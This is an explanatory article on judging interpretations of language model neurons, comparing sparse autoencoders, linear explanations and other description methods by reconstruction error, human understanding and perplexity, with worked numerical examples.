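# Judging interpretations of language model neurons by reconstruction, understanding and perplexity

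## What is an interpretation framework for neurons, and what are the three tests?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Researchers know the network's mathematics exactly, and each neuron does only simple arithmetic. But as Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* points out, they still do not know why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see.

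An interpretation framework is an attempt to close this gap for a group of neurons by describing them through a set of concepts, such as "Korean text" or "academic citation", with rules for translating neurons into concepts and back. Researchers judge a framework by three tests. Reconstruction tests whether the neurons' numbers can be recovered from the concepts. Understanding tests whether a person who knows the concepts understands the neurons. Perplexity measures how well the model still predicts text when the framework replaces the neurons.

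### Neurons and their activations

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. The attention part carries information from one token to another. The feedforward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each token separately. It multiplies the list of numbers representing the token by a matrix of learned weights to get a longer list, typically four times as long. It applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the longer list, then multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define a neuron as one position in the longer list. The number at that position for a given token is the neuron's activation, and they count the neuron as having fired when the activation is positive.

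In an example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a neuron receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Its weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has a weighted sum of about −3.02, so its activation is 0.

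Many recent models use a slightly more complex neuron, which computes two weighted sums, g and u, and has the activation σ(g) × u, where σ is the nonlinear function. This activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive, so *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats each such neuron as two units, one for each sign.

The second matrix holds one fixed vector per neuron, which determines how that neuron affects the prediction. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how the neuron multiplies this vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A neuron therefore makes some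 next tokens more likely and others less likely, either directly or by changing what later layers compute.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons, in six different layers of the open model Llama-3.1-8B, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". After the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the model gave "essential" a probability of 0.75. When the researchers ablated the six neurons (set their activations to zero), the top prediction became "crucial", at 0.33. Across 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the ablation shifted the probability of the model's preferred token by an average of 0.42, from a starting average of 0.57. When the researchers kept only these six of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, plus four that matter on a large share of all prompts, that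 probability shifted by just 0.08. Removing any single one of the six did almost nothing because the others made up for it, so studying one neuron at a time can miss this kind of effect.

### Polysemantic neurons

The "an" neurons can be described in a phrase, but some other neurons cannot. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a very small transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. One of those neurons fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated kinds of input is called polysemantic. Someone who knows only that this neuron is active cannot tell whether the text is a citation or a conversation.

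Bricken and colleagues offer superposition as one potential cause of polysemanticity. Their hypothesis is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works if the concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most text, because two concepts that share neurons will then rarely appear together. For example, a passage is rarely in both Korean and Arabic, so concepts for the two languages could share neurons. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons, from superposition, which is a theory about how the model stores concepts. It traces the observation to earlier work, including a 2020 study of a small language model whose neurons fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

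The theory is now in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, misread the classic examples. He says a neuron grows offshoots as a branch does. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. He adds that the figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what counts as a single thing.

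Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write into the residual stream. One neuron adds the token "John" in two unrelated settings: when the next words should be "John the Ripper", the name of a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron could still mean different things on different occasions, so a reader needs some way to tell which meaning applies.

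### The four parts of a framework

An interpretation framework has four parts:

- a concept set, the collection of concepts in which it describes the neurons;
- a rule for finding how strongly each concept is present on a given token;
- a rule for turning those concept values back into neuron activations;
- a description of each concept that a person can read.

Feldhus and Kopf use "concept" for any pattern or property that the model has learned to represent, described in terms a person can understand. Their examples include words starting with "anti-", direct objects and the names of capital cities.

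The best-known framework is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on another network's activations. Its candidate concepts are its own internal units, called latents. Bricken and colleagues write the decomposition as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the list of activations of all the neurons in the layer on one token (512 numbers in their model). The number fᵢ(x) is the strength of latent i on that token. The vector dᵢ is the latent's direction, a fixed pattern across the 512 neurons, and b is a constant offset. The encoder, one half of the autoencoder, computes each latent's strength by taking a weighted sum of the activations and applying ReLU, so no strength is negative. The decoder, the other half, multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results.

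Training minimises, on average over many tokens,

(squared error between x and its reconstruction) + λ × (sum of the latent strengths)

The second term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by the number λ. It helps choose between interpretations that reconstruct the activations equally well. For example, a layer might have two neurons and three concepts, with directions (1, 0) for Korean text, (0, 1) for dialogue and (0.6, 0.8) for citations. Both neurons are polysemantic, since each takes part in two concepts. If the activations are (1.2, 1.6), "citations at strength 2" and "Korean text at strength 1.2 and dialogue at strength 1.6" both reconstruct them exactly, so both have zero squared error. The penalty is 2λ for the single concept and 2.8λ for the pair, so training favours the single concept.

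Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of this kind on 8 billion lists of activations, with between 512 and 131,072 latents, and examined one with 4,096 latents most closely. One of its latents fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron picks out Arabic script in this way. At least 27 neurons contribute substantially to the latent's direction, and the neuron whose activations most closely match the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

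Training supplies the first three parts of the framework but not the fourth. The researchers chose the label "Arabic script" by looking at texts that activate the latent and checking them against a computed score for Arabic characters. For most of the latents, they had a language model, Claude 2, write the descriptions from 49 examples each.

Other frameworks fill the four places differently. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts that already have names, such as w₁ × dog + w₂ × pet. A person or a model estimates the probability that each concept is present in the input, and the weighted sum of these probabilities is the simulated activation. A researcher can also use the neurons themselves as the concept set. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue for this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They find that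 neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement.

| Part | Sparse autoencoder | Linear explanation | Neurons as their own concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept set | learned latents, often many more than there are neurons | named concepts, such as "dog" and "pet" | the neurons, sometimes split by sign |
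| Finding concept values | the encoder computes them | a person or model estimates probabilities | read off the activations and keep the strongest |
| Rebuilding activations | weighted sum of directions, plus an offset | weighted sum of probabilities | copy the kept activations, put zero elsewhere |
| Description | someone writes it afterwards, from examples | the concept's name | someone writes it afterwards, from examples |

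A framework that keeps every neuron as its own concept reconstructs the activations perfectly and explains nothing until somebody writes the descriptions.

### Cross-entropy loss and perplexity

Judging a framework by its effect on the model requires a measure of how well the model predicts text, usually cross-entropy loss. This loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a real text, averaged over all tokens and measured in nats. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, as *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) defines it. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

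Suppose a text continues with the tokens "an", "essential" and "role", and the model gave them probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.386, 2.079 and 0.693. Their average, the loss, is 1.386 nats, and the exponential of the loss, the perplexity, is 4. This means that the model did as well as if it had chosen each token from four equally likely ones. If replacing the neurons with a faulty interpretation lowers the probability of "essential" from 1/8 to 1/64 and leaves the other two unchanged, the loss rises to 2.079 nats and the perplexity doubles to 8.

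The same change to a model can raise loss and perplexity by different percentages. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations to zero in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by 2.9 percent. If the starting loss were 2 nats, this would add 0.058 nats and raise perplexity by about 6 percent. Many neurons can also remain to be explained even when the loss rises only slightly. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai counted the neurons that each of 23 open models had to keep when its loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9 percent. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

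Cross-entropy may also help explain why some neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can give the correct token a probability of 1 after A, but must split its probability among three tokens after B, C or D, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss without superposition, so polysemanticity could persist in a trained model even if Cammarata is right about superposition.

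### From three conditions to three tests

Bricken and colleagues suppose that a sparse weighted sum of concepts approximates the layer's activations well. Under that assumption, they set three conditions for the decomposition to be useful in interpreting the network.

1. People can interpret the conditions under which each concept is active, with a description that makes sense on diverse text.
2. People can interpret each concept's downstream effects, meaning what changes in later layers when its value changes, and this interpretation is consistent with the conditions of activation.
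3. The concepts explain a significant portion of what the MLP layer does, as measured by the loss.

The reconstruction test measures the gap between the true activations and those the framework rebuilds from its concept values. Reconstruction is assumed before the three conditions and is not one of them, so a framework can satisfy it and still fail all three.

The understanding test combines interpretable activation and interpretable effects. It measures how well a reader who knows the concepts can predict when a neuron will be active and what it will do to the model's output. The Arabic latent does well on both. It fires mostly on Arabic script and raises the probability of Arabic characters. When the researchers removed it on a short Arabic passage, the model's predictions of all the Arabic tokens got worse. The effects on output are valuable evidence because the autoencoder was trained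 only on activations, so it could in principle have learned patterns in the text that the model doesn't use.

The perplexity test follows from the condition about loss. It measures how much worse the model predicts real text when the rebuilt activations replace the true ones. Deleting the whole layer increases the loss, and Bricken and colleagues report their result as loss recovered, the share of that increase that the substitution avoids. It was 79 percent for the autoencoder with 4,096 latents.

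The tests can rank the same two frameworks differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders, which are sparse networks that learn to predict an MLP's output from its input, with a simpler scheme that keeps only the most active neurons and passes the result through one trained linear correction. The transcoders were clearly better at reconstructing the MLP's output, but the neurons were better at matching the original model's next-token probabilities, a measure closely related to the perplexity test. They also found the neurons about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder across their full range.

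## When is the interpretation of a neuron complete?

An accurate description of a neuron can still be incomplete, for instance if it fits only the strongest activations. "Complete" can mean four different things:

- The interpretation covers the neuron's whole range of activations, including the weak ones.
- It covers every concept the neuron responds to.
- It fits in both directions: the neuron fires when the concept is present, and the concept is present when the neuron fires.
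- It covers what the neuron does to the model's output as well as what triggers it.

An interpretation can meet one of these demands and fail another. The description "any text" covers every activation of every neuron, but a reader cannot use it to predict when a neuron will not activate. A neuron that responds to town names may activate on every mention of "the town of Rolla, Missouri", but that description would still leave out nearly all of its activations.

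### Specificity and sensitivity

Bricken and colleagues checked the fit in both directions for their Arabic-script latent. They call a latent specific if the concept is usually present when the latent fires, and sensitive if the latent usually fires when the concept is present. To label tokens without relying on the latent, they gave each token s the score

log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

The score is positive when the token is more common in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole.

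Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of all tokens but 81 percent of those where the latent fires, so a token is about 620 times as likely to be Arabic script when the latent fires. The share is only 25 percent where the latent is barely active. These weak firings on other tokens do little harm in this one-layer model, because a latent's effect on the output scores is roughly proportional to its activation.

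The latent is less sensitive than it is specific. In a random sample of text, it did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a different Arabic-script latent fired in exactly those places. Many Arabic characters also take up two tokens, and the latent fires only on the second, while another latent fires on the first. "Arabic script" therefore describes the tokens the latent fires on well, but it also covers tokens on which the latent doesn't fire.

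The researchers measured both properties together by correlating the latent's activation with the Arabic score (thresholded at zero) over 40 million tokens. The correlation was 0.74, so a linear prediction from the score would account for about 55 percent of the variance in the activation.

Statisticians usually define specificity as the share of negative cases that a test gets right, which is not very informative when the concept is rare. Suppose that 1,300 of a million tokens are Arabic and the latent fires on 1,040 of those 1,300. If 81 percent of its firings are on Arabic, it also fires on 244 other tokens, and its specificity is 99.98 percent. If only 25 percent of its firings were on Arabic, it would fire on 3,120 other tokens, and its specificity would still be 99.7 percent.

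The names also swap when the direction of prediction is reversed. Bricken and colleagues use the latent to predict the text, whereas a test of a description uses the text to predict the latent. In such a test, the 81 percent is the description's sensitivity, the share of active tokens that it predicts to be active.

### Triggers and effects

A full description of what activates a latent can still leave its purpose unclear. One latent in the same autoencoder activates on the word "the", especially in writing about materials science. This pattern seems arbitrary, but the latent's effect on the output is easier to understand. It makes words such as "magnetic", "coupling" and "scattering" more likely, and these often follow "the" in materials science papers.

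Researchers can estimate a latent's effect by multiplying its direction by the model's output weights, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. Bricken and colleagues note that this estimate could mislead, for example if the effect is too small to matter or if the latent is active only where other latents already make the same tokens very unlikely. They therefore also intervened on the running model. Removing the Arabic latent worsened the Arabic predictions but improved the prediction of a full stop. When they held the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, the output changed in line with the interpretation.

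### Influence across the activation range

Many methods describe a neuron from its strongest activations alone. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* tests how much this leaves out in ResNet-50, an image classifier. The researchers set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each image. They ranked the images by the neuron's activation and added up the sizes of the changes, starting with the highest activation. If every image mattered equally, the top 10 percent of images would account for 10 percent of the neuron's influence.

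| Images included, strongest first | Share of the neuron's influence |
|---|---|
| top 0.2 percent | 1.5 percent |
| top 2 percent | 10 percent |
| top 10 percent | 31 percent |
| top 50 percent | 77 percent |

Each of a neuron's strongest images matters more than an average image, but together they account for little of the neuron's influence. One earlier method based its descriptions on the 15 strongest images, which account for about 0.26 percent of that influence. Influence is more concentrated in later layers. The top 10 percent of images account for 12 percent of it in the first layer and 39 percent in the last group of layers.

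Weak activations can also have different triggers from strong ones. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a description based on the top images misses the animals. Neuron 140 responds to birds at every activation strength, but the kind of bird varies.

These percentages may not apply to language models. The researchers averaged each neuron's activation over a whole image, whereas a language model's neuron has a separate activation for every token and may be inactive on most of them. For the Arabic latent, most of the total activation comes from Arabic text, and a description based on its strongest activations would miss little of what it responds to.

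### Formulas and weighted sums of concepts

Combining several concepts in a logical formula can cover more of a neuron's behaviour. Mu and Andreas (2020) join named concepts with AND, OR and NOT in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. Their main test used the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network and 1,105 concepts that people had already labelled in the images.

The method first marks a neuron as on where its activation is in its top 0.5 percent, and off elsewhere. It then scores a formula by intersection over union, which is the area where the neuron is on and the formula is true, divided by the area where at least one of these holds. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The search starts from single concepts, adds one concept at a time and keeps the ten best formulas at each step. For one neuron, "water" scored 0.14, "water OR river" 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT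 blue" 0.16.

Longer formulas can correct a wrong label. The best single concept for another neuron was "bullring", which scored 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, including baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluding football fields, scored 0.17. The neuron detects sports grounds in general. Across all the neurons, the average score rose 68 percent, from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, but most of the area remains unmatched.

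Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 31 percent responded to at least some unrelated concepts. But a neuron's formula can look like a list of unrelated things even when the neuron detects only one thing. For example, the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a neuron that detects vertical rails, because the concept set had no name for them.

A high score also doesn't guarantee understanding. Mu and Andreas applied the method to a language network that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Of four formulas they show for this network, the one with the highest overlap, 0.586, belongs to a neuron they label "unclear". The formula requires a noun in the first sentence and none of the words "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody" in the second. Most pairs of sentences probably satisfy this, so any neuron that fires on most pairs would overlap with it.

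Reducing activations to on or off discards their strength, and a threshold at the top 0.5 percent excludes weak activations. A weighted sum of concepts avoids both problems because it predicts how strongly the neuron activates. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* finds such a sum by fitting a linear model to a neuron's activations on all the training images. It then adds concepts one by one, up to ten, stopping when another concept would improve the prediction too little. The explanation of neuron 136 begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. Dog-related concepts can enter the same sum with smaller weights, consistent with their appearing at lower activations.

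On images held back for testing, the weighted sums had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations of ResNet-50's neurons, compared with 0.19 for the best competing method, which gives one description per neuron. A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to only about 14 percent of the variance. A sum also handles some combinations badly. If a neuron fires equally on dogs, on pets and on pet dogs, the sum "dog + pet" predicts twice the true activation for a pet dog, while "dog OR pet" would predict it correctly.

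An extension of the logical method divides the activation range into five bands and finds a separate formula for each. It covers the range better but leaves the reader with 15 concepts per neuron that interact in complicated ways.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

Language models can write descriptions without a fixed list of named concepts. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, use one to give each neuron five descriptions. Their method has three steps:

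1. Run a large collection of web text through the model and pick 1,000 excerpts, spread evenly across the top 1 percent of the neuron's average activations.
2. Convert each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sort the excerpts into five clusters of similar texts.
3. Show a language model the 20 strongest excerpts from each cluster, with the most active tokens highlighted, and ask for a short description of what they share.

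OpenAI listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, as possibly monosemantic, meaning that it responds to a single concept. PRISM's descriptions of the neuron include numbers and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the articles "a" and "an" before certain nouns.

The researchers score a description by having a language model write ten texts that fit it, then comparing these with 1,000 random texts. The score is the AUC, the share of pairs (one fitting text, one random text) in which the fitting text activates the neuron more. Chance is 0.5 for a single description, and a perfect score is 1. An older method with one description per neuron averaged 0.64 on 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

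| Descriptions per neuron | Best description | Average description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 5, borrowed from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Comparing 0.85 with 0.64 overstates PRISM's advantage, because choosing the best of five descriptions raises the score even if the descriptions are no better. Descriptions taken at random from other neurons score 0.65 when the best of five is chosen. A fairer comparison uses one description per neuron from each method. PRISM then scores 0.75 against 0.64, and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap.

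Neither column measures completeness. A neuron can get a high best score from one accurate description and four useless ones, and no number measures how many of the neuron's activations fall outside all five descriptions. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of clusters cannot guarantee that the descriptions capture every concept.

Their own check on the activation range suggests a larger gap. When they built descriptions from the top quarter of activations, the best of five again scored 0.85. When they used the lower three quarters, the best scored between 0.69 and 0.74, not far above the 0.65 for borrowed descriptions.

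*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary from neuron to neuron. A language model drafts broad explanations from texts that strongly activate the neuron, then splits them into single conditions such as "this neuron activates on the symbol #". A clustering program groups similar conditions and picks one to represent each group. The language model then rewrites each representative over up to five rounds. In each round it proposes eight versions, and a second model, the simulator, uses each version to predict the neuron's activations on other texts. The method keeps the version that gives the most accurate predictions.

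The researchers measure coverage by counting the groups. Neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 groups in four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in the layers studied in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The researchers measure accuracy by the correlation between predicted and true activations, which ranged across layers from 0.39 to 0.66 with rewriting and from 0.33 to 0.60 without it. Rewriting therefore improves the wording of each description but adds no coverage.

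The number of descriptions a method gives for a neuron is a weak measure of how many concepts the neuron has. For one neuron in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, an older method gave a single description: the names of certain US cities, especially near mentions of universities. NeuronScope gives three: the token "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions or events, and any town anywhere in the world. These are one idea at three levels of generality, and they contradict each other about where the neuron should fire. Liu and colleagues also studied only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer. Like PRISM, NeuronScope starts from strong activations, so its first draft may omit a concept that triggers only weak ones.

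### Decomposing a neuron's weights

A method that interprets a neuron from its weights does not depend on which texts the researchers collect. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces one such method, ROTATE. It splits a neuron's weight vector into parts called vocabulary channels, each tied to a small set of related tokens.

Multiplying a weight vector by the matrix that the model uses to score next tokens gives one number per token in the vocabulary. If a few of these numbers are extreme and the rest are close to average, the vector has high kurtosis. Kurtosis is the average of

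((zᵢ − μ) / σ)⁴

where zᵢ is the number for token i, μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. The fourth power gives extreme values great weight. Avrahamy and colleagues noticed that neurons known to promote a single concept tend to have high kurtosis. In Llama-2-7B, the median neuron of this kind scored higher than 90 percent of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers.

ROTATE starts with the neuron's weight vector w and searches for a rotated version v that maximises

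λ log(1 + kurtosis of v) + cosine similarity of v and w

The first term favours a vector tied to a few tokens, the second keeps the vector close to the original neuron, and λ sets the balance between them. The method then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times in all. A language model describes each channel from its top tokens and the texts that activate it most.

The researchers tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Llama-3.1-8B. For each neuron, they sampled 100 of the 1,000 inputs that activated it most and found the channel that best matched each input. They then gave a language model the input and five descriptions, one of the matching channel and four of channels from other neurons, and asked it to choose the one that best explained the activation. Completeness, their term for the share of correct choices, was between 0.49 and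 0.60 for ROTATE and between 0.36 and 0.49 for descriptions based on sparse autoencoders, with 0.20 expected by chance.

Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that the channels cover most of a neuron's top activations. This overstates the coverage, because some correct choices are lucky guesses. If the language model guesses at random whenever no description helps, an accuracy of 0.49 means the descriptions helped on about 36 percent of inputs, and an accuracy of 0.60 means they helped on 50 percent. The 50 channels reconstruct the weight vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95, so an almost complete account of the weights leaves half or more of the sampled activations unexplained.

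The test covers only part of what the neuron does:

- The 1,000 inputs come from a collection of 2 million tokens, so the test says nothing about most of the activation range.
- The test examines only one of the two weighted sums in these neurons, the one that acts as a gate. The other usually determines the sign of the activation.
- The measure leaves out the neuron's effect on the output. When the neuron fires, all of its output channels contribute at once, so researchers cannot match one activation to one output channel.

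Other experiments fill some of these gaps. When the researchers removed one output channel and had the model put the neuron's output vector into words, the share of that channel's tokens fell by 87 to 90 percent. Removing a different channel raised it by 14 to 24 percent. The researchers also combined the input channels into descriptions of whole neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. On inputs ranked 100th to 500th by activation, a language model chose ROTATE's descriptions over those from an established method based on top activations in 63 to 69 percent of comparisons. On the 100 strongest inputs, ROTATE nearly tied with another method, which adds vocabulary information to top activations. Reading the weights seems to help most where methods based on the strongest activations have the least evidence.

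### Detection, separation and approximation

None of these measures defines what it would take for a unit to match a concept exactly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, offer a definition by treating a concept as a set of inputs. A latent in a sparse autoencoder also picks out a set of inputs, those on which it fires. Matching a latent to a concept then means comparing two sets, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for a latent to learn a concept:

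- **Detection:** the latent fires on every input in the concept, apart from cases with zero probability. It may fire on other inputs too.
- **Separation:** the latent fires on every input in the concept and on no other input in the data.
- **Approximation:** the latent's set matches the concept across the whole space of possible inputs, including regions where there is no data, with a total error of at most ε.

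Detection requires only perfect sensitivity, so a latent that always fires detects every concept. A latent that fires on tigers and cars detects both concepts but separates neither from everything else. "Tigers" is therefore an incomplete interpretation of that latent, while "tigers or cars" is complete. Finding a latent for a concept is a different task from finding a description for a latent, and the two can give different answers.

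The same definitions apply to a group of latents, which picks out the inputs on which all its members fire. A latent in a standard sparse autoencoder fires on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a concept occupies the interval from 1 to 2 on a number line, and other data lie at 0 and 3. No single boundary isolates the concept, but a latent that fires above 0.5 and another that fires below 2.5 together isolate it.

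Zhang and colleagues saw this effect in artificial data, for a concept surrounded by others. They measured the match by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of firings that are correct. One latent scored 0.405, and seven together scored 0.887. Each latent in such a group can look polysemantic when studied alone.

The researchers examined 36 sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, looking for latents that represent a token's first letter. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70 percent of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5 percent of these latents approximately matched their letter. The latent for "b", for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". A written rule for the "b" latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so a description can seem much more complete than it is even when it is tested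 on new examples.

The latents seem to have learned something closer to "this letter near the start of the token". Zhang and colleagues conclude that polysemanticity is relative to human vocabulary, meaning that a unit may look like a mixture only because people have no short name for what it detects. For example, describing the vertical-rails neuron may take a long list of familiar concepts, but only a single phrase if we coin a new concept.

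Like logical formulas, the definitions treat a neuron as either firing or not, and ignore how strongly it fires. Neuron 136 would count as a detector of both snow and dogs, although it responds to them at different levels.

### Explaining the neuron or the layer

A sparse autoencoder's latents may explain a layer without explaining any of its neurons. The autoencoder rebuilds each neuron's activation as a weighted sum over the latents, so a reader who understands every latent still has to make sense of the sum. The Arabic latent has weights of at least 0.1 (positive or negative) on 27 of the 512 neurons. If it is typical, the average neuron has weights of that size from about 216 of the 4,096 latents, and a list of 216 apparently unrelated concepts doesn't explain much about the neuron.

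This objection is strongest for a general description of the neuron. On any one token, most latents are inactive, so the sum has far fewer terms. The autoencoder can therefore explain why a neuron had a particular activation on a particular token, even when no short description covers the neuron's behaviour over all text.

One reply is that the neurons need no explanation. Their activations affect the rest of the model only through the update that the layer adds to the residual stream, and different activations can produce the same update. For example, if three neurons have the output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), activations of 1, 1 and 0 produce the update (1, 1), and so do activations of 0, 0 and 1. When a layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, at least three quarters of the dimensions of activation space have no effect on the update. An interpretation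 that reproduces all the activations therefore includes differences that don't affect the update.

The Arabic latent supports this view. Bricken and colleagues looked at the 20 strongest examples for each neuron and found Arabic script in only one example, for one neuron. Someone studying the neurons one at a time would have missed a concept that the layer uses. The six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B also support this view, since removing any one of them had almost no effect.

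But two sets of activations that produce the same update on one token can produce different updates on the next. In the three-neuron example, a change in the input might switch off the third neuron and leave the first two active, and then the updates would differ. To predict the layer's response to new inputs, we have to know what triggers the update, which the neurons compute. The same applies if we want to change the model by editing or removing neurons, or trace its computation through circuits built from them. Training also adjusts the neurons' weights, so an account of how the layer came to behave as it does must include them.

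Explaining only a neuron's update is easiest to justify in a model with one layer, where the update goes almost directly into the scores for the next token. In a deeper model, later layers transform the update first, so a reader who can describe it may still not know how it affects the prediction.

The better target therefore depends on the purpose. An account of a layer's update is enough to explain what the layer contributed to a prediction, and transcoders are designed to provide one. A researcher who claims to understand a neuron must be able to say when it fires, how strongly and with what effect. Exact predictions of every neuron's activation would also give the layer's update, because the output weights are known. Approximate predictions may not give the update accurately, because small errors in many neurons can add up, although they can also cancel out.

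## Why can a concept set that reconstructs well still be unhelpful?

Reconstruction error combines the errors in all the neurons into one number. Researchers can compute it easily, without writing any descriptions, and they train most sparse autoencoders to minimise it. But very different concept sets can reach the same low error, and some of them are useless for understanding the neurons.

### Mean squared error and unexplained variance

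Let x be the list of true activations on a token, and x̂ the list that a framework rebuilds from its concept values. The mean squared error is

MSE = average over tokens of ‖x − x̂‖²

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of the squared differences for all the neurons. Some researchers also divide by the number of neurons.

An MSE is hard to interpret by itself, because multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies it by 100. Researchers therefore compare it with the error from always guessing the average activations, x̄:

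fraction of variance unexplained = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports explained variance, which is one minus this fraction. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for guessing the average.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a framework has a single concept that tracks the first neuron exactly. For the second neuron, the framework always predicts 1, that neuron's average.

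| Token | True activations | Rebuilt activations | Squared error | Squared distance from the average, (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | (4, 0) | (4, 1) | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | (4, 2) | (4, 1) | 1 | 5 |

The MSE is 1 and the fraction of variance unexplained is 1/5, so the explained variance is 0.8. Yet we learn nothing from the framework about when the second neuron fires. Both measures weight a neuron by how much its activation varies, which may differ from how much it matters. If the second neuron determines whether the model writes "is" or "are", the unexplained 20 percent of the variance could be the part a researcher most needs.

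### Three useless concept sets with zero error

The simplest example of a concept set that reconstructs well but is unhelpful is the neurons themselves. Copying their activations gives zero error, but a polysemantic neuron is no easier to describe when it is called a concept.

Any rotation of the neurons also gives zero error. A rotation is a matrix R that turns the list of activations without changing its length, and the transposed matrix Rᵀ turns it back:

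z = Rx and x = Rᵀz

For example, rotating the activations (4, 2) by 45 degrees can give the concept values 4.24 and −1.41, with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Multiplying each direction by its value and adding the results gives (4, 2) again. There are infinitely many rotations, and most of them mix every neuron into every concept. Even if one of them matched human concepts, its reconstruction error would be no lower than the others'.

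A sparse autoencoder could learn such a rotation. Its latents cannot be negative, but it can use two for each direction, one for each sign. The autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely had eight latents for each neuron, which is more than enough for this.

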